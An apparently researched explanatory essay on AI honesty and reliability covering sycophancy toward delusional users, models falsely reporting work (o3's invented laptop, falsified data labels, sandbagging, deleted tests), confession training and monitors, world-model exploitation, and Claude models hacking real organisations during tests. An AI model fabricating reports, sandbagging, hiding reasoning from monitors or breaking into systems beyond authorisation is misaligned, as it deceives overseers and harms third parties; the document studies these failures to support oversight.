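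The simplest remedy researchers have tested is to give the model information about the user's state. *AI Psychosis* added the delusion score of the user's latest post to the prompt, which substantially weakened the escalation. This suggests the models could respond better but didn't by default. A real system would have to compute the score itself and would make mistakes.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (these rates are also invented). At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, a million users would include 700 with such signs. The detector would catch 630 of them and wrongly flag about 9,990 others, so only about 6% of its warnings would be correct. A false alarm does little harm if the model only becomes more careful about what it endorses. But if the model refuses to continue or tells the user to see a doctor, it will insult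 novelists, people playing games and people with unusual ideas.

A developer could also train the model to be more critical. Anthropic told the newspaper that it was working on having Claude treat users' theories critically and express concern about grandiose thoughts. But the model might then dismiss surprising claims that are true. A patient who has correctly worked out that she has a rare disease may sound much like one who is mistaken. A model that rejected every unlikely claim would satisfy Nozick's sensitivity condition but not his adherence condition, because it would reject her claim even though it is true.

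The tests described above would mostly miss this fault. Ibrahim and colleagues added false beliefs to their questions, and psychosis-bench uses conversations in which users become delusional, so a model that contradicted everyone could do well on both. A better test would use pairs of claims, such as an amateur's correct proof and the same proof with one faulty step, and check whether the model judges each correctly both with and without a long, enthusiastic conversation beforehand.

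Users can test some claims without relying on the model's judgement. Brooks, for example, could have asked someone else to encrypt a message with a key that neither he nor ChatGPT knew, then run the supposed code-breaking program on his own computer to see whether it recovered the message.

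## Reports of work that an AI agent did not do

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one conversation, the model wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. It had no laptop and, in these tests, no tool for running code. When testers questioned such claims, the model often invented more details to defend them. Transluce published the results as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*.

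ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had cracked encryption in a simulation and reported itself to OpenAI. Such claims are harder to check than an invented court case because a reader can't look them up. They are also believable because similar claims are often true. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) describes models that run Python and search the web while reasoning. A user who reads "I ran this in Python" can't tell from the sentence whether a program ran.

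Users of the released o3 complained too. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, who found after a few days of use that the model "tries to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts".

### Why a model invents work

Imitation is probably part of the explanation. Pretraining text contains many accounts of how people got a result, such as forum posts in which programmers mention the laptop they used. A model that has to explain where a number came from can write a plausible account of the same kind, including a laptop. Imitation explains the invented MacBook better than rewards do, since no developer would deliberately reward a model for inventing a computer.

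Training rewards could make false accounts more common. In reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, the grader often checks only the final answer, so a false account of how the model got there doesn't lower the score. If the grader also gives higher scores to answers that seem well checked, a false account can raise the score, as invented citations might.

Checking a sample of reports could remove this incentive. Suppose a false claim to have tested the code adds 0.1 to the reward if the grader believes it and subtracts 1 if the grader checks and finds that no test ran (both numbers are invented). If the grader checks a fraction $c$ of the reports, the claim changes the expected reward by

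$$0.1\,(1-c) - c = 0.1 - 1.1\,c$$

This is negative once $c$ exceeds about 9%, so checking one report in ten would be enough. The model might then write vaguer reports, such as "everything works now", which are harder to check.

Transluce also pointed to a possible cause specific to OpenAI's o-series. These models reason in writing before they answer, but the system removes that reasoning before the user's next message. If the user then asks how the model found a number, the model has the number but no record of the steps. Unless it says that it has no record, it has to guess what it did, and the guess looks like a memory. The missing reasoning can explain why the model defends a false claim in later turns, but not why it makes one in its first reply.

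Halstead and Westover found that a small detail in the prompt can affect whether a model falsely claims to have done work. They gave an o-series model code with or without a comment implying that the number 6340427 is prime. In both cases, the model found no factors and almost always concluded that the number was prime. Without the comment, however, it was much less likely to claim falsely that it had searched every possible factor. The model's account of its work therefore depended on something other than the result.

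One proposed explanation involves deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of fine-tuning a model on examples of reasoning that follows its written rules and then applying reinforcement learning. A model trained this way could still give false accounts of its work if the rewards in reinforcement learning don't depend on whether those accounts are true.

### Telling error, hallucination and deception apart

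In the broad sense, any false report that a model presents as fact is a hallucination, but developers need narrower categories to choose a remedy. Clearer tool output may help a model that misread a result, but it won't help one that read the result correctly and reported something else. Researchers at Anthropic count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. This also separates deception from hallucination in the narrower sense, in which the model believes what it made up.

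A reviewer can apply the distinction in three steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims and compare each one with the action log, in which software outside the model records every command and its result.
2. If a claim is false, check whether the model had the correct information in its context, the text it could read when it wrote the report.
3. If it did, read its reasoning for signs that it recognised the claim as false and made it anyway.

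Suppose an agent repairs a billing program and reports, "All tests pass." The agent is claiming both that the tests ran and that none failed. The table shows four hypothetical cases in which no test ran.

| Log | Information the model had | Reasoning | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command ran but found no tests | "0 tests, 0 failures" | "No failures, so everything passes" | Error |
| No test command | Record of its earlier actions missing | "I tested this earlier" | Hallucination |
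| Test command failed to start | "Test program not installed" | "I can't run them, so I'll say they pass" | Deception |
| No test command | Full record of its actions | No mention of tests | Unclear |

The last case will be common, because a model can have the record in its context without using it. The reviewer could repeat the task with a warning that someone will compare the report with the log. If false claims become rarer, they may have depended on the chance of discovery, which would suggest deception. But this result would not be conclusive, because the warning might simply lead the model to use the record more carefully.

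The log is the most reliable evidence of what an agent did, but reviewers have to read more than the final command. An agent could delete three failing tests, run the rest and truthfully report that all tests pass. The final test run would match the report, and reviewers would see that the report was misleading only if they found the earlier deletion in the log.

A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because it does not always match the process that produced the answer. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which models were told to give their reasoning a certain form or content, for example by alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5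 Thinking. A written plan to mislead is still strong evidence of deception, but the lack of one is now weaker evidence that a model is honest.

### Rates from 2025 and 2026

Developers have measured false reports mainly by giving the model tasks it can't complete as asked. OpenAI's deleted-image test of August 2025 was an early example.

The Astra card reports a "coding deception" test, which measures how often a model's final response to a coding task is misleading. Misleading responses include false reports of completed actions, access to tools, checks or work still running in the background. With the most reasoning allowed, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times Astra's. OpenAI chose tasks likely to produce such statements and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage them, so ordinary users should see lower rates.

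Despite its name, the definition doesn't include what the model believed. It covers only the first step above, comparing claims with actions, so the test probably counts sincere errors and hallucinations as well as deception. The rate therefore indicates reasonably well how far a supervisor can trust a report, but it is a poor measure of how often the model lies.

The table gives three other comparisons from the card. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the second test.

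| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken search tool | Final message does not admit that search was unavailable | 77.8% | 1.6% |
| Simulated research | Model falsifies data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Simulated coding work | Monitor raises a minor flag, for example for overclaiming success | 19.46% | 13.62% |

The search result is the clearest because the correct report is always the same, but the size of the improvement depends on the version of the test. Sol's failure rate is 10 times Astra's in the main part of the card, and about 49 times Astra's according to the percentages in the table, which come from a later appendix. OpenAI updated the test between the two. The older model failed more than three quarters of the time, so the improvement is large in either version.

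The coding figures come closest to everyday use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both models write a new one. Another model simulated the results of their tool calls. Minor flags cover much more than false reports, but OpenAI found decreases in the categories for deception and concealed uncertainty. More serious flags were rare, and the published examples for Astra involve unauthorised actions, such as using a secret key to read messages, rather than false accounts of work.

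The monitor flagged models partly based on their reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Part of the fall from 19.46% to 13.62% could therefore be because its reasoning contains less evidence. The search test examines the final message, so a model can't improve its score by leaving something out of its reasoning.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short partly on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

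The press reports give no failure rates. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and that the original Wall Street Journal report did not name the evaluations. So we can't tell whether, for example, the model's failure rate with a broken search tool rose from 1.6% to 3% or to 50%.

The cause is also unknown. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", in which an agent stops before finishing a task. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. Training against laziness could plausibly encourage false reports too, if it penalises a model for reporting that it could not finish. But the coverage does not show that this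 happened, and OpenAI still plans to investigate the regression.

### Training a model to confess

A developer can also try to get an honest account from the model itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes doing this by asking the model for two outputs and rewarding them separately.

The model first answers the user as usual. It is then prompted to write a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test can admit it without losing that reward, and receives a further reward for the admission.

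*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might work even with a judge that the model can fool. Suppose a coding model has a 10% chance of solving a problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it gets more reward on average by cheating. It could then try to trick the judge of the confession, also with a 50% chance of success. But the model can often show exactly how it cheated, and the judge can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search a whole program for hidden ones. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average by confessing honestly.

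OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that the counts "may not be exact", but presented them as facts in its answer. It then admitted in its confession that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

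As training continued, the judge became worse at detecting broken rules in the answers. The same weak model judged the confessions, but they became more accurate, and by the end the model being trained admitted nearly all of its failures. This supports the argument by Barak and colleagues, at least for a fault that is easy to point out. It is less clear that the result would hold for a fault that even a careful judge would struggle to confirm.

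OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Read literally, this is a share of all answers, so it understates how often the model failed to confess after breaking its instructions. If the model broke its instructions in half of its answers, it failed to confess in 8.8% of those answers. If it broke them in a fifth, that share rises to 22%.

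Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to report the behavior and count it as a failure, while the untrained model more often reported being unsure.

A test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, had the opposite result. The test included a warning that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. This omission matters to a supervisor because wrong answers alone could mean that the model lacked the ability.

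Confessions can't yet replace reading a model's reasoning. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the confession, the reasoning or both, and in many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with reasoning. They note that the tests were not well suited to confessions, since many measured whether a hint had influenced the answer rather than whether the model had done something wrong. But confessions also work when the model produces no written reasoning, which could become important if models like Astra reveal less in their reasoning.

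### Mistakes the model has not noticed

OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This follows from the method's design, which rewards the model for an evidence-backed account of what it believes it did and needs no record of whether the answer followed the instructions. A model that is 95% sure it followed an instruction can honestly report that it did, but even if the model is perfectly calibrated, one in twenty such reports will be false.

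In the billing example, a confession might therefore expose the agent that knew the test program was missing. It would probably not expose the agent that read "0 tests, 0 failures" as a pass, since that agent would sincerely repeat its mistake. A simple program that checks the number of tests in the log would catch that mistake. A confession might also reveal that an agent deleted tests, which a program that checks only for a passing result would miss.

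A denial is also much harder to check than an admission. When a model reports that its work contains no serious fault, the judge has to examine the work itself, which is the task confessions were supposed to make easier. A more capable model might learn to admit small faults that the judge would find anyway and omit those the judge would miss. The word-count experiment provides little evidence about this risk, because the fault was obvious once someone looked for it. The risk also makes "genuine confusion" an uncertain diagnosis, since a model that concealed a fault well in both outputs could look confused to an examiner.

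Barak and colleagues point out that even an honest confession may leave out a problem that the developers never thought to ask about. A confession covers a list of instructions and whether the model obeyed them, while reading the model's reasoning can reveal a problem that nobody anticipated.

Anthropic has tried other methods on models that generate statements they believe to be false. The methods that worked best were fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and using prompts that encourage honesty. The researchers imagine a "truth serum" that would make a model truthful to the best of its knowledge. Such a model would still report tests that it wrongly believed it had run.

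### Supervisors and safety researchers

OpenAI gives two reasons for treating false reports as a safety problem. A model that misrepresents its work interferes with human supervision, and the behaviour may indicate a general tendency to put finishing a task ahead of safety. The second reason is more speculative because it applies only if the model recognised that its report was false. The first applies whatever the cause, since a supervisor who approves untested billing software makes the same bad decision whether the agent lied or misread a message.

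People hand long tasks to agents because they don't have time to do the work themselves, so they rarely have time to repeat it. They decide what to do next based on the final report. An error in that report can spread further if another agent builds on it, because the second agent's log will record only that it used the information it received.

False reports are a particular risk in safety research because developers use its results to decide whether a model is safe to release. In Apollo's test, described in the Astra card, the model worked on a simulated study of AI welfare. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When questioned afterwards, the model sometimes stood by its false claims or failed to correct them. When Astra was told in the prompt that inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models, it produced no false labels in 20,000 runs.

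That contrast suggests that the falsification was not just careless labelling, because explaining the stakes probably wouldn't have eliminated careless labelling completely. But the original rate was so low that the prompt can't have made much difference in absolute terms. Apollo also warns that Astra's low rate is not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. In a separate evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute found no instances of Astra sabotaging safety research without being told to.

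Researchers who use agents can protect themselves by having someone else repeat a random sample of the work. If an agent has falsified 2% of the labels in a large dataset, a person who relabels 50 randomly chosen items has a 64% chance of finding at least one false label ($1 - 0.98^{50}$). To raise that chance to 95%, the person would have to relabel 149 items.

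## A game-playing agent trained inside a learned simulation

Generated content can also mislead a system that learns from it. In 2018 two researchers trained agents to play the video game Doom entirely inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what an environment will do next. Some of the agents almost always survived in the simulation but did no better than random movement in the real game. Developers now train and test robots in much larger world models, which generate video, and the same failure can occur there.

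### Building the simulation

In the Doom scenario "Take Cover", monsters shoot fireballs from across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average over 100 games exceeds 750. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, proceeded in five steps:

1. An agent that moved at random played 10,000 games, and a program recorded the frames and actions.
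2. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it, learned to turn each frame into 64 numbers.
3. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.
4. A small controller learned to choose actions using only these predictions.
5. The researchers moved the controller to the real game.

The recurrent network estimates

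$$P(z_{t+1}, d_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the compressed frame at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $h_t$ is the network's memory, and $d_{t+1}$ records whether the player dies next. To run the simulation, a program samples the next frame from this distribution, the controller picks an action, and the program samples again. A language model generates text in the same step-by-step way.

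The controller had 1,088 adjustable numbers, compared with about 1.7 million in the recurrent network. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of the controller in the simulation and produced new ones similar to those that survived longest.

The simulation reproduced much of the game. It stopped the player at the walls and could move several fireballs at once, but it couldn't keep the number of monsters correct.

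### Monsters that stopped shooting

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some runs. When a fireball began to form, the controller could extinguish it by moving in a particular way. This does not work in the real game. The controller also received the recurrent network's memory $h_t$ as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. This access made it easier for the controller to find movements that disrupted the simulation.

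To fix this, they made the simulation more random by raising a setting called the temperature, $\tau$. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the network gives a monster a 10% chance of firing, a temperature of 0.1 lowers that chance to about 3 in 10 billion, while a temperature of 1.15 raises it to about 13%.

The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. The numbers after ± show how much the scores varied.

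| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it never learned to dodge. Putting out fireballs seems the more worrying failure, because the simulation did contain the danger and the controller learned to remove it.

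At a temperature of 1.15, the simulation was harder than the game, so the controller did better in the game than in training. At 1.30, the simulation was too hard for the controller to learn much, although its scores in the game varied less.

The controller with the highest simulated score did worst in the real game. The simulated scores aren't strictly comparable, since each temperature produces a different simulation. But the researchers could find the best temperature only by testing in the real game, and the equivalent test for a robot would be harder to run.

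### Why planning finds the errors

A planner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward tends to pick one whose prediction is too high. Suppose five actions are each worth exactly 10 points, and a model estimates their values as 9.1, 12.6, 8.4, 10.7 and 9.2. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the second action, predicts 12.6 points and gets 10.

More options make this worse. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate is too high by this much on average:

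| Number of actions | Average overestimate of the chosen action |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 10,000 | 7.7 points |

The planner loses nothing here because every action is equally good, but it does lose points when the model's estimates are more accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose a familiar action is worth 10 points and the model estimates it accurately, while 100 unfamiliar actions are worth 5 points each and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 4. The highest estimate among the unfamiliar actions will average about 15, so the planner will usually choose that action and get 5 points instead of 10. Ha and Schmidhuber give the same explanation for their controller's failures, which usually occurred in situations unlike the training data.

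*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this into a theorem about policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ in reality, with later rewards discounted, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies such that

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

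So the model ranks the policy that is worse in reality above the better one. The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or all policies score the same in either the model or reality. Considering only policies that are close to the best doesn't avoid the problem. The paper also shows that a wrong reward function in the real environment could produce any such reversal, so model exploitation is closely related to reward hacking.

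The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the reversed policies may differ by a trivial amount and training may never find them. The paper therefore also asks when large reversals are impossible. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of next states. Reality and the model can't disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each if the planning horizon is at most

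$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The horizon here is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to rewards at each step, so a discount of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when $\delta$ is 0.01 and 101 steps when $\delta$ is 0.0001. A model that is 100 times more accurate therefore allows planning only about nine times as far ahead.

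But $\delta$ is the error in the worst situation, not the average one. If a simulation gets even one situation completely wrong, such as by making a fireball vanish, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon is only 2 steps. The formula shows why long plans are risky, but it can't be used to certify a simulator like the one for Doom.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to estimate where the model is unreliable. Developers can train an ensemble, several world models that start from different random settings, and measure how much their predictions disagree. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to differ elsewhere. The planner then maximises a penalised reward

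$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an unfamiliar action has a predicted reward of 12.6 and an uncertainty of 3, and a familiar one has 10.7 and 0.4. If $\lambda$ is 1, the penalised rewards are 9.6 and 10.3, so the planner picks the familiar action. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, they are 11.1 and 10.5, and it picks the unfamiliar one. A large penalty also makes the planner reject good actions that it has little data about. A harsher method, MOReL, treats highly uncertain steps as leading to a state that the agent can never leave.

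Training an ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation as training one. An ensemble also fails when all its models make the same mistake, just as semantic entropy fails when a language model repeats the same false answer.

Sampling several predictions from one model takes less compute, but their spread can understate the error. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) sampled eight predictions for each of 64 recorded sequences from a humanoid robot. The ratio of spread to error, which would be 1 if the two matched, was 0.665 for a large world model and 0.275 for a small one, which the researchers call "confidently wrong".

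Newer methods try to detect bad predictions directly. *WoVR* (2026) warns that training a robot policy on hallucinated sequences rewards it for exploiting the model's errors rather than making progress on the task. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a model that scores each predicted sequence for hallucination, and reduces the influence of severely hallucinated parts on training. This is similar to the penalty $\lambda u$, but the scoring model can also make mistakes, which a policy could learn to exploit.

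Developers can also keep the predicted sequences short and start each one from a recorded real situation. If each step has a 1% chance of introducing a serious error, a sequence of 10 steps has about a 10% chance of containing one, compared with 63% for 100 steps. However, a short simulation may end before a mistake by the agent has consequences. In Doom, for example, it could end while the fireball is still in the air.

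The most direct remedy is to collect more real data where the model is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber described a loop that alternates between acting in the real environment and retraining the world model, though one pass was enough for their simple tasks. Amigo and colleagues needed many more passes for a humanoid robot that had to lift a box by its handle. In the original world model, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into the hand. In another run, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

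The researchers ran these policies, which exploited the world model, on the real robot and retrained the model on recordings of the results. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. The final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot. A policy trained to imitate human demonstrations succeeded in 7, but ten attempts are too few to show which is better. The comparison also didn't include a policy trained in the world model before it was retrained, so it doesn't show how much the extra data helped.

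This method requires people to use expensive hardware to run policies they know are flawed. Each round also corrects only the exploits already found during training.

Exploitation doesn't always ruin a policy. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports several comparison runs in which robot policies partly collapsed into actions that made little sense in reality but earned high rewards in the world model. These policies often still worked well on the real robot. This may be because they had already been trained before their training in the world model, whereas the Doom controller learned everything there.

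### Testing robots in generated video

A world model can also test a policy trained elsewhere. The policy receives a generated image and picks an action, and the world model then generates the next images.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted its video generator Veo 2 to evaluate robot policies. The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. In the main test, eight versions of a policy attempted 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each eight-second video showed success. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

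Researchers usually report two measures of agreement. The correlation $r$ is 1 if predicted and real success rates lie on a straight upward line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures errors in ranking. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate from any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences. Suppose three policies actually succeed 70%, 50% and 40% of the time, and the simulator swaps the best two. The largest differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the MMRV is about 0.13.

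Recent results are mostly good. *RoboWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared their simulators with real tests of policies from RoboArena, a public robot benchmark. *PolaRiS* (2025) got a much worse result when it used a video model in more varied scenes. The DeepMind row covers one policy tested with new backgrounds, distracting toys and unfamiliar objects.

| Test | $r$ | MMRV |
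|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld, eight policies | 0.989 | – |
| Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations, six policies | 0.983 | 0.002 |
| DeepMind, one policy in changed conditions | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Video model tested in PolaRiS | – | 0.22 |

PolaRiS presents a competing kind of simulator, so its researchers had some interest in showing that video models fall short. But their explanation that earlier successes came from narrower scenes is plausible. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953, but with another simulator, not real robots.

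Simulated and real success rates can differ even when they are highly correlated. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality and the simulator predicts 40%, 60% and 80%, the correlation is 1. DeepMind's simulator underestimated success rates, while the ones in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) overestimated them. Such a simulator can help a developer choose between two policies, but it can't establish that either is reliable enough to use. The figures also compare averages, so they don't give the probability that a particular simulated success would also occur in reality.

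The correlations also provide little evidence about exploitation, because DeepMind's policies learned from human demonstrations and were not rewarded in training for finding errors in the simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw. The Doom table shows how large the gap between simulated and real scores can be.

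Video simulators are more clearly useful for finding hazards that would be dangerous to stage. DeepMind's team added hazards to images of a scene and looked for unsafe behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team then reproduced both behaviours on the real robot with props. A hazard found this way can be confirmed easily, but a simulation that shows no hazard is much weaker evidence of safety, because the video may be wrong.

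Developers of self-driving vehicles are adopting the same approach. The survey lists policy testing among the uses of GAIA-3, a world model for driving from the British company Wayve. Another system, OmniDreams, generates only what the vehicle's sensors would detect and leaves traffic and physics to AlpaSim, a conventional simulator. This should prevent generated cars from driving through each other, but someone has to build and maintain the simulator.

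### Physical errors that persist

Contact between objects is a recurring weakness in learned simulations. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its model imitated the movement of robot arms closely but had trouble with the objects the arms touched. DeepMind reports the same difficulty, especially with small objects. In one of its videos, a new object appears while the gripper is handling a different one.

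General video generators make similar errors. *PhyGround* (2026) collects videos from generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, in which unsupported objects hover, still objects start moving by themselves, solid objects pass through each other and glass doesn't shatter. In *VGI-Bench* (2026), a laptop tilts but the cup lying on its lid stays in place, and a second car appears partway through a maze. The benchmark's analysis suggests that such errors are more likely when a video has to reach a goal, since a generator may violate physics to produce an ending that looks right. This would be a serious fault in a robot simulator, where the ending is used to judge whether the policy succeeded.

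Automatic judges may miss physical errors in generated videos. *Principia* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could tell physically consistent videos from ones that broke physical laws. Most did little better than chance, and the best was right only 67% of the time. RoboWorld used GPT-4o to score its videos, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* used GPT-5. If a box jumps into a robot's hand in a video, such a judge could record a successful grasp. The high correlations suggest that these mistakes were too rare to distort those rankings, but training a policy against the judge's scores would reward it for causing them and could make them common.

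### How generators blend their training examples

Some impossible objects come from the way generators fill the gaps between training examples. Many image and video generators, including Veo, are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates how to change the image to make it more like the training data.

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied the problem with single numbers instead of images. Their training data clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest cluster, so it would practically never occur in the data. The trained model still produced some values between the clusters.

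The correct direction is down towards 1 just below 1.5 and up towards 2 just above it, so it should change abruptly at 1.5. The network learned a smooth transition instead. It pushed samples near the middle only weakly either way, and some got stuck there. This happened less often with more training data or with clusters that were further apart.

The same thing can happen with images. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on pictures that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and it sometimes drew the same shape twice in one picture. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with extra or missing fingers. No training picture contained a hand with six fingers, but such a hand looks like a small variation on real ones.

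The researchers could detect many of these errors because the model's estimate of the final image kept changing during the last steps. On the artificial datasets, a filter based on these changes removed more than 95% of the impossible samples and kept 96% of the possible ones. These experiments used still images and simple data, so they don't establish why an object suddenly appears in a robot video. A generator that doesn't keep objects consistent from one frame to the next could produce the same error without blending.

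## Real computer systems that models took for a simulation

Whereas the Doom agents treated a simulation's errors as facts about the game, several language models in 2026 treated real computer systems as part of a simulation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access, and two of the three kept describing the internet as simulated long after they had reached it.

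### The July disclosure

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to find secret information, the "flag", on another machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an outside company, Irregular, provided the environments. The prompts described them as simulations without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected to the internet. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

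Anthropic began its review after OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, whereas Claude used a connection that was already open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the access.

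Six runs went wrong, according to Anthropic's post. Four involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same company, while Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model accounted for one each. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) and PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) both emphasise the three organisations, which could suggest that there were only three such runs.

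The total rose to seven in September, when Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a January run by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that the first search had missed. A second search, covering about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

### How each model judged its target

Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company with almost the same name as a real one. When it failed to find the flag in the exercise, it looked further and came across the real company's website. It eventually recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

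Opus 4.7 was mainly wrong about whether it had permission. Anthropic later replayed parts of one run and inserted questions. The model said the company was a real, operating business 89% of the time, and claimed authorisation to access the system 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted this authorisation, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, so that its fictional target would install it. Early in the run it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct.

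Mythos 5 needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and to get the address it tried to obtain a phone number and the money to pay for one. Anthropic says a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. When 15 outside systems installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

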